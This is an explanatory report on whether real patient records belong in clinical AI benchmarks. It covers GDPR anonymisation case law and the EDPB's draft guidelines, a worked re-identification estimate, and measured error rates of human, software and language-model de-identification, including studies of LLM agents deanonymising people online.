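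Liu and colleagues trained software on the original MIMIC notes and on synthetic versions of them rewritten by models, testing each version of the software on notes of its own kind. Both predicted death in hospital and readmission within 30 days about equally well. Assigning diagnosis codes, which requires finer detail, was 4 to 10 per cent worse with notes that the models had rewritten in one go. In a smaller check, 90 to 97 per cent of the statements in the rewritten notes agreed with the originals, but the rewritten notes kept only 59 to 81 per cent of the original facts. Synthetic notes may therefore be good enough for broad predictions but not for tests that depend on a single line in the record.

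Real records do not solve every problem, however. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed a trial by Bean and colleagues that used scenarios written by doctors. The models identified the right condition 95 per cent of the time on their own, but the figure was 34 per cent when people used them for the same kind of scenario.

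Raman and colleagues estimate that 12 percentage points of the gap came from people describing the problem differently from doctors, 19 from the back-and-forth conversation, and the other 30 from what people did with the answers. A better test could include the first two, but a fixed test cannot measure the third. Replacing the scenarios with hospital records would not have closed that part of the gap, because a record does not show how a patient would talk to a chatbot or whether she would follow its advice.

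### Tests that still need real records

Substitutes for patient records are good enough for checking medical knowledge, ruling out weak models and finding faults in software before it handles patient data. They also suit public leaderboards, where anyone should be able to read the questions.

A hospital that wants to use a model on its own notes should test it on those notes, because invented cases will not contain its abbreviations, templates and habitual errors. Researchers also need real records to estimate how often a model makes a dangerous mistake in practice, since whoever writes an invented set decides how many rare or difficult cases to include. Tests of de-identification software need real records too, as the Antwerp team found. None of these tests requires publishing the records, so they can be run inside a hospital's closed environment.

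The two Spanish sets are harder to justify on these grounds. Each has 62 hand-picked cases, so they could not measure how often a model fails in ordinary practice. The doctors had to prepare narratives anyway and could have invented the patients. This would have made little difference to ClinTreatES, because its reference answers are treatment plans, which a doctor can write as well for a fictional patient as for a real one. It would have weakened ClinDiagnosES more, because later tests or the course of the illness can confirm a real patient's diagnosis.

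## When a published case counts as anonymous under the GDPR

Whether hospital cases should be published depends largely on whether a doctor's edited text is still personal data. Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, deciding whether a person is identifiable means considering "all the means reasonably likely to be used, such as singling out", by the controller or by somebody else. Relevant factors include the cost and time of identifying the person, current technology, and foreseeable advances. The recital does not settle whose means count besides the controller's, or whether a text can be anonymous for one holder and personal data for another. Both questions matter a great deal for test sets.

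### Four judgments on identifiability

The EU's Court of Justice set the basic rule in Breyer (2016), a dispute over websites run by the German government. The sites logged visitors' IP addresses, which internet providers reassign from time to time. The government could not tell who had used an address, but the provider could, and German law seemed to give the government ways to get that information, for example after a cyberattack. The Court held that in those circumstances an address was personal data in the government's hands. It added that a way of identifying someone does not count if the law forbids it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

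Scania (2023) concerned the identification number that a manufacturer gives each vehicle. The number alone identifies only a lorry, but it is personal data for a parts dealer that can find out who owns the lorry. The Court held that it then indirectly becomes personal data for the manufacturer that supplies it. A company that publishes case narratives is in a similar position, because it may be unable to identify anyone itself but gives the text to people who might be able to.

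OC v Commission (2024) is the closest of the four to a clinical case. The EU's anti-fraud office issued a press release accusing a researcher of misusing a grant. The release left out her name but gave her sex, her nationality, her father's occupation, the size of the grant and the location of the institution that hosted her project. A lower court found no personal data in it, but the Court of Justice overturned that finding. The release was written for journalists, including investigative journalists who are better at research than an average reader, so the lower court should have considered what they could find out.

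EDPS v SRB (September 2025) concerned comments that the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected from shareholders of the failed Spanish bank Banco Popular. The SRB replaced the names with codes, kept the key and sent the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte. *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard* (2026), a note by the law firm William Fry, explains that coding can prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, in which case the data may not be personal data for that recipient. But the SRB should still have told the shareholders about Deloitte, because it could identify them when it collected the comments. By the same reasoning, a hospital that collects information from patients and plans to pass it on must tell them about the recipient, even if the recipient will not know who they are.

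### The EDPB's draft method

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) turned these judgments into a method in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which update an opinion from 2014. It adopted them in draft on 7 July, and the consultation closed on 30 October. The EDPB has not yet published a final version, but the law firm Freshfields expects it to be essentially the same (*Anonymous or not?*, 2026). Anyone who had already assessed a dataset as anonymous under the 2014 opinion does not have to start again. This could help the makers of the two Spanish sets, which date from March 2024, but only if somebody carried out such an assessment, and the datasheets do not mention one.

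The EDPB first asks whether the information relates to a person, and then whether that person is identified or identifiable. A case narrative describes the patient's health, so it clearly relates to a person, and only the second question is difficult. Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, which does not require a name. A case can still count as anonymous if the chance of identification is not zero, as long as it is insignificant in reality.

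Whether a published case is anonymous depends on whose perspective one takes, so anyone who anonymises data should first decide for whom the data are meant to be anonymous. A recipient that works on another body's instructions has to judge the data from that body's perspective. If a hospital hires a company to test a model on the hospital's cases and can identify the patients, the cases are personal data for both. The same applies to the Antwerp notes, where the hospital was the controller and the university its processor. An independent recipient, such as the research institute in the EDPB's hospital example, can judge the data from its own perspective.

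A company that collects cases for its own test set probably resembles the institute, as long as it keeps the cases to itself. But if a holder is reasonably likely to pass data to a third party, and nobody can rule out that the third party has means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person, the EDPB regards the data as personal for that transfer and for the recipient's later processing, and indirectly for the holder too. A company that gathers narratives in order to publish them should therefore assess from the outset whether its readers have such means.

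The EDPB cautions against assuming that data is anonymous because nobody is motivated to identify the people in it. A lack of motivation is hard to demonstrate and may change, and people can identify someone by accident. For example, a neighbour might recognise a patient's story in a test set without trying to.

Legal and contractual bans on identifying people also carry different weight. Following Breyer, the EDPB generally assumes that people obey a legal ban unless there is concrete evidence that they would break it. A contractual ban, such as the one in PhysioNet's signed agreement, can only support technical protection. The ban on re-identification in the European Health Data Space should count for more because it is part of a regulation. Lewis Silkin's *Schrödinger’s data* (2026) notes that the British regulator is more willing to recognise contracts when organisations share data with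 selected recipients, and questions whether parts of the EDPB's draft go further than the case law. None of this helps with a published case, because no law or contract forbids a neighbour to recognise someone.

### Why publication changes the answer

In one of the EDPB's worked examples, a research institute has a table of patients' sex, year of birth, shortened postcode and diagnosis. It has never released the table and has deleted the original data. Anyone who knows the first three facts about a person, and that the person is in the table, could link that person to their entry.

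The institute has strong security and prevents its staff from copying the table. It still assumes that the table might leak one day, and considers authorised staff, accidental recipients, hackers, public authorities and anyone who might get a copy from them. It concludes that a leaked table is extremely unlikely to reach people who know the patients personally. The staff had no contact with the patients, and no record exists of who was included. So nobody who might realistically see the table would know that a particular person is in it.

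This reasoning does not hold when the cases are published openly. A patient's friends and relatives can download them as easily as a researcher can. Some may know that she is included because she mentioned the consent form or her doctor talked about the project. The EDPB considers that "anybody may be able to access" public data by reasonably likely means. It lists partners, friends, colleagues, neighbours and investigative journalists among the people whose knowledge may matter, although not all of them will be relevant in every case.

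Fritz and Pfleger (2026), two lawyers who analysed the draft, agree that publication widens the range of people to consider, but think the range still has limits. In their view, a company that publishes a dataset online may not have to consider foreign intelligence agencies, though it may have to consider cybercriminals or unethical competitors. In *Anonymisation After SRB*, the newsletter writer digidata criticises the EDPB's list as "adversarial sprawl" that could turn every assessment into a worst-case assessment. The writer still supports a high bar for publishing detailed health data, and wants regulators to treat controlled access differently.

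Chatzitheodorou (2026), in *It's all 'relative'*, points out that withholding a dataset from a person's relatives does not prevent someone else from using the relatives' genetic information to identify that person in it. Few case narratives contain much genetic data, but some name a rare inherited mutation that a relative may have discussed online.

The EDPB offers two ways to assess whether data are anonymous. Under the contextual approach, the assessor examines what each relevant person or organisation could realistically do to identify someone. Under the simplified approach, the assessor ignores the differences between them and treats the data as personal if any method of identification exists. The simplified approach is only a precaution, so a patient who complains cannot use it to prove that the data are personal. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) suggests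 that it may be the more defensible starting point for sensitive data. For data that anyone can download, the two approaches are similar, because the contextual one must also cover a very wide range of readers.

### A worked example

Suppose the neurologist writes up another patient, who has a muscle disease that affects one person in 100,000. The text describes a 52-year-old school bus driver who fell at her daughter's wedding after her legs had been getting weaker for a year. It mentions that she had stopped taking antidepressants that winter, and gives her test results, diagnosis and treatment. The neurologist has removed her name and record number, the dates, the town and the hospital.

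The EDPB's technical test has three criteria, and data that meet all of them are safely anonymous. One criterion, No Record Isolation, requires that no combination of details in a dataset belongs to only one person. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* (2026) describes the EDPB's example, a table listing the sex, date of birth, postcode and autoimmune disease of five patients. The table fails this criterion because every row is different.

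A set of 62 case narratives will also fail. For the set to pass, every patient would need to share all their details with another patient in it, but even two women of the same age with the same disease would have different test results. The set could pass only if its makers removed details until the cases matched, which would make it useless as a test of diagnosis.

This failure is only weak evidence that a patient could be identified. The bus driver may be the only 52-year-old woman among the 62 patients, but millions of other women are 52. Estimating how many people outside the set fit the description is more useful.

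If the hospital serves one million people, about 10 of them have the disease. About half of those are women, and a five-year age band covers about one sixteenth of people if ages are spread evenly over 80 years. The expected number of matches is therefore 10 × 1/2 × 1/16, or about 0.31. Since the patient is known to exist, this is best read as the expected number of other people who match her. The chance that nobody else matches is then about 73 per cent (e to the power of −0.31), so she is probably unique among the hospital's patients by diagnosis, sex and approximate age alone.

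The result depends heavily on how closely a reader can place her:

| Where the reader knows she lives | Population | People with the disease | Others expected to match her sex and age band | Chance that nobody else matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A particular town | 20,000 | 0.2 | 0.006 | More than 99% |
| The hospital's area | 1 million | 10 | 0.3 | About 73% |
| Spain | 49 million | 490 | 15 | Almost none |
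| The EU | 450 million | 4,500 | 140 | Almost none |

These figures assume that the disease is equally common in every place, at every age and in both sexes, that doctors have diagnosed everyone who has it, and that all the patients in the area go to this hospital. Real diseases are less evenly spread. If almost all patients are between 50 and 80, they fall into only six age bands, so the expected number of other patients at the hospital who match her rises to about 0.8 and the chance that she is unique falls to about 43 per cent. An inherited disease may also cluster in a few families or villages.

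The table shows how much leaving out the hospital protects patients. The Spanish datasheets mention only European medical centres, which makes them less informative but protects the patients. The remaining details can cancel this benefit. If one in 2,000 women of that age drives a school bus, the expected number of other matches in the EU falls from 140 to 0.07, and the wedding makes another match even less likely.

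A stranger could not learn the patient's name even from a unique match, because there is no public list of people with the disease. The estimate is more useful for judging how sure someone who already has a particular woman in mind could be that she is the patient.

No Linkage is the criterion that addresses the risk from strangers. Data fail it if someone can connect a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same person in another dataset. In the EDPB's example, a board game shop deletes its customers' names, but their purchases still match the lists of games that people publish on a website. A stranger trying to identify the bus driver might look for a post in an online support group, a fundraising page or photographs of the wedding.

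The EDPB thinks that data are likely to meet this criterion if nobody has recorded the information elsewhere and it does not correlate with other records. A patient's blood test from one morning is fairly safe because the values will be different the next week, but the wedding and her job are not. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make it faster to gather and combine scattered public information, so a search that is too laborious today may become easy while the case is still online.

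Data fail the No Inference criterion if someone can draw a conclusion from them that is both specific (about one identifiable person) and meaningful. A conclusion is meaningful if it relies on the data, goes beyond general knowledge, and could affect that person's rights and interests if used. The case would fail because a wedding guest who reads it will realise who fell and learn that she had been taking antidepressants and stopped.

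The EDPB suggests checking whether a conclusion relies on someone's data by removing that person's record and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. If the bus driver's case were missing from the set, the guest would learn nothing about her antidepressants. A reader might also use the case to work out how her disease usually responds to treatment, but that conclusion could come from a textbook, so it does not count as relying on her data.

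### When a criterion fails

A dataset that fails a criterion may still be anonymous, so the assessor has to check whether the failure lets anyone single out a person. PPC Land describes the EDPB's example of a cinema survey with 30 free-text questions. Almost every set of answers is unique, but nothing connects them to a particular customer, so the survey can be anonymous. If someone can link a record to other data, the assessor applies the three criteria again to the combined information.

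Case narratives describe events that other people saw, such as the bride's mother falling at the wedding, whereas nobody else knows what a customer wrote about the seats in the cinema survey. So the published text about the bus driver is probably personal data. The same text might well be anonymous in the developer's hands if the developer kept it private and had no connection with the patient's town.

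The neurologist could reduce the risk by leaving out the job, the wedding and the antidepressants, and describing the patient as "a woman in her fifties". On the same assumptions as before, about 280 women in the EU would fit. A wedding guest might still suspect who she is, but would have little reason to be sure. The EDPB does not treat an uncertain guess as identification. In one of its examples, a method correctly works out one employee's salary in a large organisation, but nobody can tell which employee it got right, so the method does not count as effective.

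A husband who knows every test result could perhaps still recognise his wife in the shortened case. He could then distinguish her from all other patients, which is what the EDPB means by identification, but he would learn nothing new. The judgments so far concern IP addresses, vehicle numbers, a press release and shareholders' comments, so it is hard to predict how a court would treat a case that only the patient's closest family could recognise.

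The EDPB regards a dataset as anonymous only if the chance of identification is insignificant for every person in it, so a low average risk across all the cases is not enough. If 61 of the 62 Spanish cases are anonymous and one is not, the whole file falls under the GDPR unless the makers handle that case separately.

### Two fines for IQVIA

Regulators have rejected claims of anonymity for health data without names. On 23 September 2026, Italy's data protection authority fined the Italian branch of IQVIA, a health data company, €7 million over a database on about one million patients of 800 family doctors. According to the EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), each patient had a permanent code that let the company follow them over time. The code, combined with year of birth, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and location, made it possible to single patients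 out by reasonably available means. The authority also found information that directly identified about 3,370 patients.

IQVIA had used the data for studies and delivered the results as aggregated reports (Rijo, 2026, *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients*). The company reserves the right to appeal (Quotidiano Sanità, 2026, *La replica di Iqvia*). In France, the regulator had fined another IQVIA subsidiary €5 million in May over two health data warehouses, one of which received data from about 14,000 pharmacies (CNIL, 2026, *Health data*). As in Italy, the regulator rejected the argument that the data were anonymous (GRC Report, *France’s Privacy Regulator Calls IQVIA’s Bluff With €5 Million Health Data Fine*).

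A small test set has no permanent codes and covers far fewer people, so the comparison is limited. But a narrative is similar to IQVIA's code in that it puts one patient's symptoms, tests and treatment together in order. If the two Spanish sets describe the same 62 patients, a reader can also match the diagnosis in one to the treatment plan in the other.

### The American list

The United States has a more mechanical rule than the GDPR. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes the purpose of de-identification as legal rather than technical, which is clearest in HIPAA. Under HIPAA's "safe harbor" method, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone and record numbers, email addresses, full-face photographs, all dates more exact than the year, ages over 89, and places smaller than a state, apart from the first three digits of some postcodes. The hospital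 must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. Alternatively, a qualified expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small.

As first written, the bus driver's case would nearly meet the safe harbor. Her age is under 90, and the list does not mention jobs, weddings or rare diseases. But its last entry covers any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code, which a cautious lawyer might apply to the wedding. A neurologist who realises that the guests would recognise her also has actual knowledge that she could be identified, so the safe harbor no longer applies.

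The GDPR has no equivalent of HIPAA's list of 18 kinds of detail to delete. A European doctor may leave in the month of admission if nobody could use it to identify the patient, whereas an American hospital that relies on the list must delete it. But a European doctor who deletes all 18 kinds of detail cannot be sure that this is enough. The EDPB expects an analysis of the text, the people who may read it and what they can find out. This takes far more work, and digidata complains that the draft gives small companies and hospitals the right questions but no usable procedure for answering them. European teams that use HIPAA's list for a case narrative should treat it as a first pass.

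### Patients who have died

The GDPR covers only living people, but Recital 27 lets member states make their own rules for dead people's data. Denmark applies the GDPR for ten years after a person's death. Spain's data protection act lets relatives and heirs ask to access, correct or erase a dead person's data. In the US, HIPAA protects health information for 50 years after death.

A case about a dead patient can still contain personal data about living people. If the narrative names an inherited disease and a reader recognises the family, it reveals something about the children's risk. A developer that receives an edited text often cannot tell whether the patient is alive, so it would need to ask the doctor before relying on the patient's death to treat the case as outside the GDPR.

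### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of 19 November 2025 would have amended Article 4 of the GDPR to make whether information is personal data depend on who holds it. Information would not have been personal data for an organisation with no reasonably likely means of identifying the person. According to PPC Land, under another clause data would not have become personal for an organisation merely because a later recipient could identify someone.

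Under that clause, a company that could not identify the bus driver could have put her case on Hugging Face and treated it as non-personal, even if every wedding guest who read it knew who she was. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected in a joint opinion on 10 February 2026. They argued that the proposal went beyond codifying the case law, and that the clause contradicted the SRB judgment, under which data can become personal when their holder gives them to someone who can identify the person.

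A commentary in the National Law Review also notes that a definition focused on identifying people by name may miss those whom an organisation can single out and act on through a permanent code, as in the IQVIA cases. It suggests that legislators address singling out explicitly.

The member states' governments have since rejected the Commission's definition. Roussanov, Vibbert and Vermosen noted in July, in *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), that a compromise text had reportedly dropped it, and the Council of the EU left it out of its October position. If the European Parliament accepts the omission, the line of cases from Breyer to SRB will continue to govern published narratives.

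The Commission's proposal would also confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests when they build and run AI systems. It would add an exception to Article 9 for health and other sensitive data that remain in training or test data despite a developer's efforts to keep them out. The developer would have to remove such data on finding them or, if that would take disproportionate effort, at least keep them out of the system's output. This exception would do little for clinical test sets, because their makers include health data on purpose. The proposed definition of scientific research matters more to those makers, since a project that meets it could more easily use the research exception in Article 9.

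Freshfields estimated in July that legislators were unlikely to adopt any change to the definition before late 2026 or early 2027. Negotiations with the Parliament are still to come, so even early 2027 now looks optimistic.

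## How well de-identification of clinical text works

In the bus driver example, the neurologist removed the driver's name, the dates, the town and the hospital without missing any. In practice, human readers and programs miss some identifiers, and researchers have measured how many.

Studies of de-identification usually report two figures. Recall is the share of the identifiers in a text that a reader or program finds, and precision is the share of the marked items that are identifiers. If a case contains ten identifiers and a reader marks twelve items, nine of them correctly, recall is 9/10, or 90 per cent, and precision is 9/12, or 75 per cent. Low recall leaves personal details in the text. When precision is low, medical content is deleted too. For example, a program may mark the "Wilson" in Wilson's disease as a surname, which could remove the answer from a test of diagnosis.

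### What human readers miss

Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues tested how well clinicians find identifiers in 2,434 nursing notes from an older version of the MIMIC collection (*Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, 2008). Three clinicians from local hospitals marked the identifiers separately. A program then searched for anything they had missed, and a fourth clinician settled the disagreements. The resulting reference list contained 1,779 identifiers. One clinician found 81 per cent of them on average, with individual results ranging from 63 to 94 per cent. Two clinicians together found 94 per cent and three found 98 per cent.

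Two clinicians together missed 6 per cent of items, and three missed 2 per cent. If their errors had been independent, two would have missed about 4 per cent (0.19 × 0.19) and three less than 1 per cent, so they tended to overlook the same items. A second reader still helps a lot.

The list includes 54 names of patients, 175 of relatives or representatives, and 593 of clinicians. A doctor who removes only the patient's name from a case would leave most of the names in place, and a husband's name can identify his wife almost as easily as her own.

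Clinicians did better in a newer British study. In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025), clinicians marked identifiers in 3,650 radiology and pathology reports from Oxford hospitals, with two people reading each report. One reader found 98.6 per cent of what the other had marked. Every disagreement arose because one reader had missed an identifier, and the two always agreed once somebody pointed it out. These reports average only about 130 words, which makes them easier to check than a long discharge letter. The figure measures agreement between two people, so it leaves out any identifiers that both missed.

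Identifiers missed by both de-identification software and human annotators can be common. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, studied 100 notes on children with cancer, in which three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. Language models removed another 414 items that the annotators had not marked. An expert checked 49 of these and confirmed that all were identifiers.

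In the ten notes where people and models disagreed most, marking every occurrence of the newly found terms raised the number of identifiers from 1,531 to 1,758. The annotators had therefore found at most 87 per cent of the identifiers in those notes, though they probably did better in the rest. Most of the missed identifiers were local terms, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital. Staff there see the abbreviation every day and may not think of it as a place name.

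*Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models* found the same problem in emergency notes.

In one study, annotators had classed 2,066 French clinical notes as free of identifying details, but de-identification models found such details in 65 of them, or about 3 per cent. Researchers score software against human annotation, so a program can get a lower score for finding details that the annotators missed.

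None of these studies describes its annotators as the doctors who had treated the patients. The doctors behind the two Spanish sets edited their own cases, and the error rate when doctors do this is still unknown. It could be lower than in these studies, because a neurologist who writes a new narrative need not copy any names into it and may recognise local details that could identify the patient. It could be higher, because people are bad at proofreading their own writing and may not notice their own hospital's abbreviations.

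### What software misses

Older programs look words up in lists of names and places, and search for patterns such as telephone numbers. Neamatullah and colleagues' program also used lists of the hospital's patients and staff. It found 96.7 per cent of the identifiers in the reference notes, but a quarter of what it removed was ordinary text. On new notes, the team estimated that it found 94.3 per cent of identifiers, about the same as two clinicians. It missed no patient's name in either set of notes, but the team thought it was probably not accurate enough for publishing medical data.

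Newer programs learn from notes in which people have marked the identifiers. They can do very well on similar notes and much worse on others. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a program of this kind that found 39 per cent of the names in a set of nursing notes, where dictionary tools found 97 per cent.

MedDeID, the Antwerp software, shows a smaller drop. Hellemans and colleagues tested it on 300 hospital notes that two doctors had marked separately before agreeing on a reference. MedDeID found 98.9 per cent of the identifying characters and removed only 0.24 per cent of the other text. The doctors found 98.8 and 98.5 per cent, but the comparison slightly favours them because they helped to write the reference. On 100 notes from a general practice, MedDeID's recall fell to 87.0 per cent.

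The version of MedDeID trained only on invented notes did worse on the hospital notes, at 96.1 per cent, but better on the general-practice notes, at 90.3 per cent. The team attributes this to a program trained on one hospital's real notes also learning that hospital's habits. In one experiment, changing only the format of patients' names lowered the hospital-trained version's recall by 19 percentage points. The Spanish sets combine cases from eight specialties and an unknown number of medical centres, so a program tuned to one hospital would be a poor choice for them.

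*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) notes that de-identification does not work equally well for all demographic groups, so some patients may get less protection than others.

### Language models as editors

General language models can look for identifiers without being trained for the task. The LLM-Anonymizer, developed by a team in Dresden, runs such a model on the hospital's own computers, asks it to list the patient's details, and deletes them from the letter. Its best model, which has 70 billion parameters, removed 99.24 per cent of the identifying characters in 250 German clinical letters.

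The percentage of identifying characters removed doesn't show how many clinical letters still contain some. In the developers' earlier test on 100 letters, the best model removed about 98 per cent of identifying characters but left some in 19 letters. The test counted only the patient's names, date of birth, address and record number as identifying, so a letter could pass with the name of the hospital or a relative still in it.

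Kuo and colleagues compared nine systems on the Oxford reports. The table shows four of them beside the clinicians.

| Reader or system | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician, compared with a second clinician | 98.6% | 96.7% |
| Microsoft's de-identification service | 95.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4, given ten examples | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| AnonCAT, after training on local reports | 85.0% | 97.8% |
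| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), given five examples | 99.0% | 7.7% |

Llama 3 has the highest recall in the table because it deleted a lot of medical text, including diagnoses and symptoms. A test case edited this way would be useless, so high recall has little value without precision.

Another small model, Google's Gemma 7B, invented an injury from a month earlier in one patient's history, translated some of the text and recommended treatment. These models date from 2024 and newer ones are much better, but an invented injury would be especially harmful in a test set because the reference answer would still be based on the original case. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), a survey of de-identification with language models, is largely about this kind of damage to clinical information. Deleting or replacing only the items that a model lists, as the LLM-Anonymizer does, avoids most of this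 damage because the model never rewrites the text.

Palacios and colleagues tested more recent models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 96.0 per cent of the identifiers in the children's cancer notes, with a precision of 88.3 per cent. Stanford's TiDE, a purpose-built system, found 75.9 per cent, although the team had switched off the list of known patient details that TiDE normally uses. Of Claude's 211 misses, 61 were local identifiers such as abbreviations and building names. When the team named these categories in the instructions, the number fell to 13.

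Better instructions help de-identification software, but someone has to know which local terms to mention. A hospital can list them, but a company that receives cases from doctors in several countries probably cannot, which is a good reason to run the software before the cases leave the hospital.

### Why a high recall still leaves names in a set

If a doctor or program has a 99 per cent chance of catching each identifier, and each case contains ten, the chance of catching all ten in a case is 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent. In a set of 62 cases, about six would still contain at least one identifier. The chance of catching all 620 identifiers in the set is 0.99^620, or about 0.2 per cent.

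Repeating the calculation with other values shows how quickly small error rates add up. The first three rows use the average recall of one, two and three clinicians in the nursing notes.

| Chance of catching each identifier | Cases with nothing missed | Cases out of 62 with a leak | Chance that no case leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% (one clinician) | 12% | 54 | Almost none |
| 94% (two clinicians) | 54% | 29 | Almost none |
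| 98% (three clinicians) | 82% | 11 | Almost none |
| 99% | 90% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.6 | 54% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 0.06 | 94% |

For a 95 per cent chance that the whole set is clean, the makers could afford to miss only about one identifier in 12,000.

The calculation assumes that every identifier is equally easy to catch and that missing one does not make missing another more likely, but neither is quite true. A tired reader may miss several in the same case, and a program that does not recognise an abbreviation will miss it every time. The average number of missed identifiers is still 6.2, but they may fall in fewer cases. In the extreme, if a reader caught either all ten identifiers in a case or none of them, the expected number of leaking cases would be 0.6 and the chance of a clean set 54 per cent.

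The number of identifiers matters just as much. The Antwerp hospital notes contained about 14 each and the general-practice notes about 40, so ten is a reasonable estimate for a letter copied from the record. A narrative a doctor writes from scratch may contain only two. With two identifiers per case and a recall of 99 per cent, about one case in the set would leak an identifier, and the chance of a clean set would rise to 29 per cent. Writing cases from scratch may therefore protect patients more than better software would.

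A missed identifier does not always reveal the patient. In the Oxford reports, more than 99 per cent of the names belonged to staff. But a doctor's or clinic's name shows where the patient was treated. Knowing that would cut the expected number of other patients with the bus driver's disease, sex and age band from about 140 in the EU to 0.3 in the hospital's area.

Software and people tend to make different mistakes, so using both is better than using either twice. *Development of an Open-Source Annotated Glaucoma Medication Dataset From Clinical Notes* describes how 480 notes were run through the de-identification program Philter. Two ophthalmologists then read the results and found ten remaining identifiers: seven names of private clinics, two mistyped dates and an address. They corrected these and read the notes again. Philter had also deleted about six harmless words per note, which they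 did not restore.

De-identifying a small test set by hand is quite feasible. Neamatullah and colleagues report that clinicians can de-identify about 18,000 words an hour, so one person could de-identify 62 cases of 300 words in about an hour. MedDeID's automatic step for replacing dates and ages made errors in 3.4 per cent of those items in the hospital notes, but an editor can avoid this problem in a short case by writing "three days later" instead of a date.

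### What remains after perfect redaction

As the bus driver's case shows, a text with no names, dates or places can still describe only one person, and news reports can reveal who it is. Palacios and colleagues cite a study of hospital discharge data from Washington State that included the hospital, diagnosis and doctor but no patient names or addresses. Of 81 patients named in news stories, 35 matched exactly one record. Some of the doctors behind the Spanish sets work in traumatology and emergency medicine, and local newspapers often report accidents. Their cases leave out the hospital, if the datasheets are right, but a narrative may describe the accident in more detail than a discharge record does.

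Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tried to identify patients directly from clinical notes. They used Philter to remove the identifiers from 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of a New York hospital. They trained a small language model on most of the notes to guess six facts about each patient: sex, borough, the year and month of the note, whether the area was rich or poor, and the type of insurance. For other patients, they searched a database for people who matched the model's guesses and picked one at random.

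The best version of this re-identification attack chose the right person 0.34 per cent of the time, about 37 times as often as always guessing the most common value for each fact. The model identified the patient's sex correctly in more than 99.7 per cent of cases and could predict the patient's borough somewhat better than chance from the diagnosis alone.

The attackers had two large advantages: thousands of notes from the same hospital with the right answers attached, and a database that contained every patient. Even so, more than 99 in 100 of their guesses would have been wrong, and they would not have known which were right. The EDPB does not normally treat such a guess as identification.

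Jiang and colleagues apply the rate to city dwellers across the United States and estimate that more than 800,000 people are exposed. This estimate is hard to accept, because an attacker who picks at random from everyone who matches will succeed less often as the database grows. But a real attacker would not have to pick at random. Jiang and colleagues point out that social media and web searches could narrow the list, and that an AI agent could do the searching.

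### AI agents that search the web

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested LLM agents with web access on online profiles, not medical records. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from descriptions of their posts. The agents correctly named 226 of the users (67 per cent), and about nine in ten of the names they gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

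The agents also tried to identify scientists from partly redacted interviews about their use of AI. Of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the agents appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. The researchers had to judge the matches themselves, so the number of correct identifications is uncertain.

The forum users and scientists were easier to find than most patients would be. The forum users had published their identities and perhaps did not care much about anonymity, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. The scientists had described work that they had also published. A patient with a muscle disease may have left nothing comparable online for an agent to match. But patients who have written about their illness online have, like the scientists, published details that an agent could match.

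A skilled investigator could use the same clues as the agents, so the main change is the lower cost. At four dollars a case, searching for every patient in a set of 62 would cost about 250 dollars, so an attacker no longer needs a reason to pick a particular patient.

In an experiment in *Man vs the machine in the struggle for effective text anonymisation*, a GPT model recognised celebrities in anonymised texts almost three times as well as people did. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about celebrities, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary patients. It is more relevant to patients whose illness made the news.

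Dataset makers can use the same methods to check their own data. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) describes models that try to restore what an editor has removed, and proposes running them before release to find risky documents. The tests used Wikipedia, court rulings and synthetic clinical notes, so the method's value for real patient records is still unclear. A hospital could also have an agent try to identify its patients before sharing the cases, provided that an agreement keeps the text and the search terms private.

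### Details that are both useful and revealing

Editors cannot remove every revealing detail from a case without losing some that matter for treatment. Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built *MedPriv-Bench*, a set of 805 questions, to test this conflict. They took published case reports and had a language model add invented sensitive facts of four kinds: stigmatised behaviour such as drug use, mental health, social circumstances such as homelessness, and indirect identifiers such as a prominent job. They then wrote questions that do not ask for these facts directly but that a model could answer better by using them.

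The right answer to a question about wound care may depend on whether the patient has somewhere to live. A model that mentions the patient's homelessness gives better advice but also reveals more about the patient. Depending on the model, 31 to 80 per cent of answers disclosed at least one of the added facts. When the researchers told the models to protect the patient's privacy, the range was 30 to 50 per cent. The models disclosed indirect identifiers less often, at 4 to 27 per cent of those added, even though these are the facts most likely to identify someone.

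Limiting the length of answers greatly reduced disclosures. When told to protect privacy, GPT-5 mini disclosed private information in 39.4 per cent of its answers, but in 5.7 per cent when it also had to stay under 100 words. Its usefulness score fell only from 4.87 to 4.57 out of 5. This suggests that many of the disclosures were unnecessary, and a doctor could probably also remove a good deal of private information by shortening a case narrative.

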